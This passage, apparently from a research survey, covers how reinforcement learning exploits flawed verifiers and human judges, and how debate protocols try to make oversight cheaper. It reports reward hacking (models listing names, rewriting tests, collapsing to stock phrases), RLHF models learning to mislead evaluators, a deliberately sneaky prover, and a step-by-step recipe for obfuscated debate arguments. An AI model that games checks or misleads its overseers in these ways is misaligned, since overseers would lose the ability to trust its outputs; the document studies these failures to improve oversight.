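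Flaws that nobody planted can have similar effects. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The verifier tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the examples, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

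They then trained two identical models with different verifiers. The second verifier changed the names of the trains before applying the rule, so a list of named trains would fail but a real rule would still pass. The gap between how often a model passed and how often it found a real rule kept growing with the first verifier and stayed near zero with the second. In this case a simple extra check removed the flaw, but somebody had to understand the flaw to design the check.

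Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from weak software tests. Zhang trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks that had either about three tests each or about 105. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the resulting models did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. Over 400 training steps, the share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow, and the models had been writing the same wrong programs before training. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

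*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, so rewarding a wrong answer to one question can make that answer more likely for others, and rejecting it can make it less likely everywhere. If training only made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong would not change, and the model would inherit the verifier's errors without amplifying them.

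Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model, 64 multiplication questions and a verifier that always accepted one wrong answer per question. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one question. When the same wrong answer passed on every question, the share after training averaged 16%, and single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. This fits the other experiments, since "python" worked on every sum, while the wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly specific to one task. Li and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, because a model this small may not behave like a large one.

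A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether a rising reward means that more answers are correct. Suppose the share of answers that pass rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of answers, verdicts and parameters can't reveal this decline by itself, because the record would be identical if every accepted answer were correct.

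Developers therefore need audits, in which a more reliable verifier checks some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used audit results to correct a language model's training, and the model then gave more correct answers and fewer wrong answers that passed verification. Audits use some of the resources that the less reliable verifier was meant to save. *Checking the Checkers* covers one experiment in which preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier at every second training step.

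### Training on human approval

Human verifiers also have flaws that a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve. Asking people to judge every output would cost too much, so the study used substitutes. A model trained on human judgments scored answers to questions about long stories, and code earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

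The researchers then had people judge 250 outputs per task from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

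| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. Models trained on true correctness misled the evaluators far less often.

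In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code. It cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well.

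The critics repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts alone may therefore not explain the original result. The critics did not repeat the tests on people. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect for programming.

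Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story simulates a person who has no time to read it. People did find these particular models harder to judge after training, but the figures are weak evidence about normal training for the story task and somewhat better evidence for programming.

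*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write sales descriptions for simulated customers, and real people preferred its descriptions to those of the original model 56.2% of the time. Training a model to please an artificial judge can therefore also make it better at pleasing people, although a description people prefer need not be false.

### Cheating that spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that models that learned to cheat in the kind of training used for commercial systems went on to misbehave more broadly. A model can cheat a coding test, for example, by rewriting it or by ending the program before the test can fail. Zhang suggests that the effect depends on the behaviour being understood as cheating. If so, an honest mistake that gets past a weak test may not have the same effect.

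A related experiment found a smaller effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated its tests. The model showed no misalignment on the main measure but some in further tests of deception. It learned to cheat by imitating examples rather than by discovering through rewards that cheating worked.

Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) combined the two methods in *Countdown-Code*. Their models could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the solution. After training on a set of examples, about 1% of which showed cheating, some models began to cheat during reinforcement learning, which then spread the behaviour to other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* adds that only two of the six models did this to a large extent.

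### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for making its answers easy to verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. The model became accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one did so more slowly and less reliably.

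They then used a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that was often about a thousandth of its size.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns them for convincing wrong ones.
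3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers had trained only with the small verifier. By the end, these solutions were correct more often than the original model's and just as easy for people to judge. The game worked poorly when the verifier was far too weak or as large as the prover.

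In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, while keeping the answer. In their tests with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9%. The prover in their version of the original game was right only 22.3% of the time, though they think this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

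Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. Both methods also need problems with known answers, and an overseer may not have those answers for harder work. Rewarding models for winning debates is one proposed alternative.

### Pressure without intent

The game deliberately trains the sneaky prover to write wrong solutions that look right, which shows how close this research is to misuse. Ordinary training can have a similar effect unintentionally. An adversary looks for outputs that get past a verifier, and reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error, even if the model has no intention to deceive and doesn't understand why an output passes.

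*Checking the Checkers* reports that some AI judges approve an answer that consists only of a colon. It also reports that when researchers trained a model with a judge that tended to favor certain opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Defences against attackers can therefore also be useful in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a security technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs, to find a verifier's flaws before a model does. But repairs may not last. In an experiment from *Checking the Checkers*, researchers taught a judge to reject the strings that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses seen without the repair. A new search then found other strings that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of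 the time.

A developer who notices such a failure can stop the training, repair the verifier and restart from an earlier copy of the model. A fact-checker or journal cannot stop or restart an adversary's training. An adversary with access to an automated checker can use its outputs as rewards to train a model to write false articles that pass. The checker's error rate on ordinary articles would then greatly understate its error rate on the adversary's articles.

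## Debate: protocols that make checking cheaper

A person who judges an AI system's answer without help has to find any flaw in it. In a debate, a second AI system earns a reward for pointing out the flaw, and the person only has to confirm that it is there. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way.

1. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer.
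2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system made the most true and useful statements.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle one fact about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places. A system loses if it switches to a different line of argument, so the debate follows a single path through the possible arguments. That path is evidence about the other paths only if both systems chose the best replies they had.

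After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate, so the judging costs fall mainly in training.

### Splitting a claim until it is easy to judge

A claim with many parts needs a more structured debate. One system, the proposer, splits its claim into sub-claims, and the other, the challenger, chooses which one to attack. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose the proposer answers 173.

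1. The proposer has to give a count for each half of the range. It gives 97 for the numbers below 512 and 76 for the rest.
2. The correct counts are 97 and 75, so the challenger attacks the upper half.
3. The proposer splits the upper half in the same way, and the challenger again picks a part with a wrong count.
4. After ten splits only one number is left, say 1,001, which the proposer has counted as prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 143, and the proposer loses.

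If a total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, so a challenger that knows the correct counts always wins against a false total. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether one number is prime. A debate about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers.

Irving and colleagues show that the method extends to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For each such problem, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly. The proof treats the problem as a game by writing it in the form "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, after which the judge accepts?", and the debaters play out those moves. A judge who sees only an answer and a certificate, with nobody to criticise them,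 can handle only problems in NP.

A single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the known method rewrites the whole problem as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this fails when the problem depends on human judgments or on a database such as the web, because the method needs a formula and nobody has one for a person's answers. Debate doesn't need the formula, since the judge can answer the last question.

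A debate's judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a proposer that writes down the result of every step of a computation and a challenger that names one faulty step. The judge reads only that step's number, result and two inputs, which is 23 binary digits for a computation with a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of digits the judge needs to read grows at most logarithmically with input size.

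Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know the exact number of primes in each range to see which count is wrong. For real AI systems, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as something to test in each setting. They also worry that judges might reject true statements that contradict their beliefs, or fail to follow a long debate.

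### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument much more easily than an opponent can refute it. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many steps that no one can efficiently find the wrong one. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument fails.

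Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Suppose the proposer claims that this number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so the challenger knows that at least one of the ten sub-claims is false. But a challenger that could always pick the right range would learn another digit of a factor in every round, and could soon factor the number. Without that ability, the challenger has to guess and will almost certainly end up attacking a range that contains no factor, so the judge will rule for the proposer.

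Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge. The challenger can explain that factoring is far harder than testing whether a number is prime, so its failure to find the factor means little. They were more concerned about arguments on physics questions, which they met while running debates between people. A dishonest debater can build one without knowing where it will go wrong:

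1. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the sub-claim would help your case if everyone accepted it.
3. Argue that it is true and that it supports your answer, then repeat the process many times.

Some of the sub-claims will probably be false, and together they can support a false conclusion, even though each one sounds like something an honest debater would say.

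The judge cannot easily penalise such arguments, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest challenger can insist that it contains a mistake without saying where. Spot checks barely help, because they usually miss a single wrong step among many.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate between systems with limited computing power can establish little more than what those systems could verify by working through the whole argument. This is much weaker than the PSPACE theorem suggested. The limit matters because experts are often justifiably confident in answers they could not support with a complete argument that a layperson can check step by step.

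### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by no longer repeatedly splitting claims into sub-claims. The proposer writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger reads all of them and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer can no longer hide a flaw in a sub-claim that nobody can evaluate, because the challenger can predict how a person would judge each step.

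The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs slightly more computation than the argument takes, and the judge needs much less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgments on which people disagree. Suppose the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves out one study because of its methods. It has to state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the challenger disputes this figure, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

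The number of ratings grows in proportion to K², where K limits how far small changes in the human judgments can move the final result. For example, if K is 2 and the probability of each judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than two points. If small changes at every step can add up, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then saves no work. Even when the number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, it can be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step needs about 20 million ratings at K = 1, though a tighter analysis might reduce this.

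The main limitation is that the proposer has to write out the full argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a short computation by an AI system can have a human-checkable version that is far too long for the system to produce. For a large change to a program, the proposer would have to document why every piece of code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they don't cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

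### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting but made the challenger's task easier by no longer requiring it to locate the error.

1. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The challenger estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The proposer selects a sub-claim for further debate and states whether the challenger's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
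4. The two repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The proposer scores by correctly identifying the direction of the challenger's error, and a larger error earns a higher score. In the RSA example, suppose the challenger knows that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so it gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the challenger's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. The proposer therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw from both sides.

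An honest challenger can win on average with computing power comparable to its opponent's, even against an obfuscated argument, but some true arguments fail. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the original claim needs every one of them. A dishonest challenger can use the same estimates, giving each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and saying that exactly one is false, which would make the original claim false. The proposer can then show only that one estimate was 10 points too low. To prevent this, the proposer must find an argument in which small errors about the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. If it cannot, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true.

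Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that answering correctly pays off on average over many questions. The challenger's winning strategy can depend on the proposer's, so the proposer's strategy has to be fixed first. The proof constructs the challenger's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but developers would have to find it through training. The computation also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

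The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of when an argument is stable enough. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### Limiting the sensitivity of an argument

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that claims a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers support it.

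Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer lists 66 of them, two-thirds, as sound papers that support the assumption. If less than a majority of the 99 qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. A challenger that doesn't know which entries are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one.

If the proposer lists only 50 of the 99, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and picking one entry at random might find it only one time in 50.

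The sensitivity of a split, written ρ, measures this difference. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17 and the others need none, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion is false and the challenger picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

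The table applies this definition to other majorities. The last column is relevant to debates with three levels of splitting.

| Supporting papers claimed, out of 99 | Fewest false entries if there is no majority | Chance that a random pick finds one | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
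| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |

The full protocol repeats the random pick at several levels.

1. The proposer answers the question, splits it into q sub-claims and states whether each is true. Under a rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, these statements must imply its answer.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately.
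3. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights.
4. The proposer splits that sub-claim in the same way. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the sub-claim that remains, and the proposer wins if its statement about it was right.

If the original answer is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting another false statement, where ρ is now the agreed limit. A false answer therefore loses a debate of depth d with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims in each split, a limit of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1/64. An exhaustive search would have to answer all 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom of the full tree of sub-claims, but a false answer has less than a 5% chance of winning 191 debates in a row, each of which takes one human judgment.

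Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions. In the new protocol, an honest proposer evaluates 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 per debate.

Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy for each side regardless of what the other does, and this holds for each question separately rather than only on average. An honest proposer that knows the answers and has a low-sensitivity argument never loses.

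The protocol defeats the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 without finding a factor. The claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, because an error about any one range overturns it, so the proposer would lose at once under a limit of 4. An honest proposer whose argument needs ten sub-claims to be true would also lose. Raising the limit admits such arguments but removes the reduction in checking. If every split has 99 sub-claims and needs all of them, ρ equals q, and ρᵈ is the full 970,299.

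Mathematical proofs usually have this form, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require formal proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. Li and colleagues argue that the restriction is natural outside mathematics, because an argument based on imprecise human judgments deserves suspicion if one small error would overturn it. That reasoning suits a survey of research papers better than a claim such as "this program has no exploitable flaw", which one counterexample refutes.

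### Why another protocol cannot do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε (for ε < 1/2) needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, 95% reliability requires at least 58 judgments. The bound applies even if an honest challenger helps the judge and both can see the entire tree.

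It counts both the judgments that people make and those that the challenger predicts, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where people answer one question but the challenger has to predict how they would answer all the others.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn a person's answer to a question is to ask them. It also assumes that the final questions are all different and that the answer to one need not reveal anything about another. Real judgments are more regular. Someone who rejects one study because it had no control group will probably reject similar studies for the same reason. A protocol that exploited such regularities might need fewer than ρᵈ judgments, but nobody has shown how to do this with a guarantee for human judgment in general.

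Chen and colleagues study an extreme case of structure, in which the answers follow a polynomial of low degree. They show that a verifier can then check a computation that uses many answers by looking up only one, provided that a cheating prover has limited computing power. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert a person's judgments.

### One system and a fallible reviewer

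Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, the right incentives for them to oppose each other, and honesty from at least one of them. They ask when a single prover is enough. It cannot be for every problem, because if the result depends on each of many human judgments being right, the verifier has to check them all. But if the result stays the same when any 1% of the judgments change, the verifier needs to check only on the order of 100 of them, however many the computation uses.

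This condition is closely related to low sensitivity. Li and colleagues note that if changing any fraction ε of the judgments leaves a result the same, its sensitivity is at most on the order of 1/ε. Their challenger also does much less than the one in the 2018 proposal. It calculates weights and picks at random, and for a majority vote a short program could do both. But the single-prover protocol requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while a debater can work out its sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

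Both approaches assume that human judgments are correct. Suppose instead that a person wrongly rules against a true final sub-claim 2% of the time. An honest proposer would then have a 98% chance of losing at least one of the 191 debates, so rejecting any answer that loses once would reject nearly every true answer. Asking five people each time and taking the majority would reduce that chance to about 1.5%, but this would require 955 judgments and would work only if people made their mistakes independently.

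Zhang and colleagues build human mistakes into their protocol for reviewing one AI system's claim. Let q now stand for the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the reviewer divides the score by the probability that a false claim would pass that check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. The rate stays within δ even if the AI system adapts its answers to earlier questions.

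In the conference example, suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements and each check tests one at random with 98% reliability. A schedule with one conflict passes a check up to 95.1% of the time, so the reviewer needs 60 passed checks to limit false acceptance to 5%. A correct schedule might pass all 60 only 30% of the time. Checking each requirement once would take a third as many checks, limit false acceptance to 2% and accept a correct schedule at least 67% of the time. Random checks do badly here because a single conflict makes the claim that the schedule is correct false, which gives the claim a sensitivity of 20 in Li and colleagues' terms.

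Small checks work better when each one tests the whole claim. To test whether a table of numbers C is the product of tables A and B, a reviewer can choose a random list x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This avoids multiplying the two tables, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, with the same total effort for each method. In their model, the reviewer does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. The reviewer does each small check correctly at least 98.9% of the time, and a wrong product passes all five at most about 3% of the time. This advantage depends on how much easier the small checks are for a person, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

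## What debate experiments found

The theorems about debate assume debaters that never make mistakes and judges that follow the rules. Experiments use language models and people in these roles and measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict.

### The standard test

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers so that they can check whether it led the judge to the right one. They choose a judge who can't reliably answer the questions alone. Two copies of a stronger model argue for different answers, and the judge, a weaker model or a person, picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In the early trials, they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

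*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges spent more than 1,000 hours on the study.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
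| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. A marked quotation worked like a certificate because it proved a fact the judge could not otherwise learn. A debater with the wrong answer could quote selectively, but the opponent could quote the omitted passage. When the judge can read everything, there is less to gain from debate because a debater can only point out what the judge has overlooked or misunderstood.

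*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random. But random sides make consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a model would choose the right answer 70% of the time. A judge who always believes the model scores 50% if researchers assign the model's side at random, but 70% if the model defends the answer it thinks is right. A debate protocol that scores 60% therefore beats consultancy with random sides but is still worse than trusting the model's own choice.

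### One critic and an answer in plain view

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. Their judges saw the whole problem and the whole answer, and the consultant always defended its own solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

1. A proposer solves the problem.
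2. A critic, which is the same model, reads the solution and states whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

In consultancy, the critic is missing and the proposer argues alone.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For right solutions, count the ones the judge accepted (hits), the wrong ones it accepted (false alarms) and the right ones it rejected (misses). Then

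F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The same formula gives an F1 for wrong solutions, with correct rejections as hits, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the right solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones is 78% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 can therefore rise a lot when accuracy rises only a little.

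The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims itself. These figures come from a review of transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked claims: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99%, 98% |
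| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic judged solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge kept checking claims after the critic had spoken. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the two conditions were always present or absent together, these pairings can't show whether either would be enough alone.

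In every pairing, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them. This was true even in the two pairings where debate had no effect, so the gap did not predict whether debate would succeed. A critic can help only if it judges solutions better than the judge does. A developer can measure this beforehand with a sample of similar problems whose answers are known.

Debate helped mostly by catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, it cut false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed false rejection. Suppose 60% of solutions are right, the judge accepts 90% of those, and debate cuts its false acceptance from 50% to 41%. By the screening formula, the correct share of accepted solutions rises from 73% to 77%. The gain is useful, but 77% is far below what an overseer would want for high-stakes work.

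The later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant, which used extra computation without adding a critic, did not close the gap on the programming problems. For a single verdict, one independent critique therefore gives most of the benefit of debate and requires less verification.

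### Human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

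Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.61%). After the debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched to a wrong one. If some people had simply guessed again, there would have been about 14 corrections for every 10 new mistakes, so the arguments do seem to have favoured the truth.

The debate group's final accuracy is less impressive, because someone flipping a coin would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Their final accuracy was nine percentage points below the debate group's, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

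Voting helped more than discussion. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Other participants discussed a debate in a chat room, but this didn't improve on what they had concluded from reading it.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief, debate significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other models. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training and had little left to learn. Debate improved people more consistently than it improved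 the models, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than people were, even after its decline.

The five human conditions had 507 participants in total, and several comparisons were too small to be conclusive. In one condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question instead of the one debated. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. No subject experts checked the statements. Each question depended on a single fact, so judging the answers was difficult in a different way from judging a long proof or a large program.

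### Letting the systems agree

Debaters with assigned sides must keep arguing even when the other side has convinced them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets debaters switch answers. Two different models answer a question, and if they disagree, they look for the premise or step their disagreement depends on. In each of up to five turns, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

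Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process and 49.2% after a debate. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading arguments from both models with no exchange between them, and 19.6% with no help. The debates evidently didn't help these judges choose between the two answers, since choosing at random would have scored 50%.

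However, the judges made few decisions of their own. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the stronger model's initial answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new method, with no discussion or judge, though the new method did better for one of the two pairs (67.6% to 64.9%). The new method's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

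Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes both models are trying to find the truth. If they are, and they have different blind spots, they may well correct each other. But two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would accept it. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to combine advice from honest experts than about how to catch a dishonest one.

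### Oversight as the difference in ability grows

In all these trials the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated what happens as that difference in ability grows. The researchers had many models play against each other in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents.

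They gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

At d = 400, that is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from a public website where people vote for the better of two answers.

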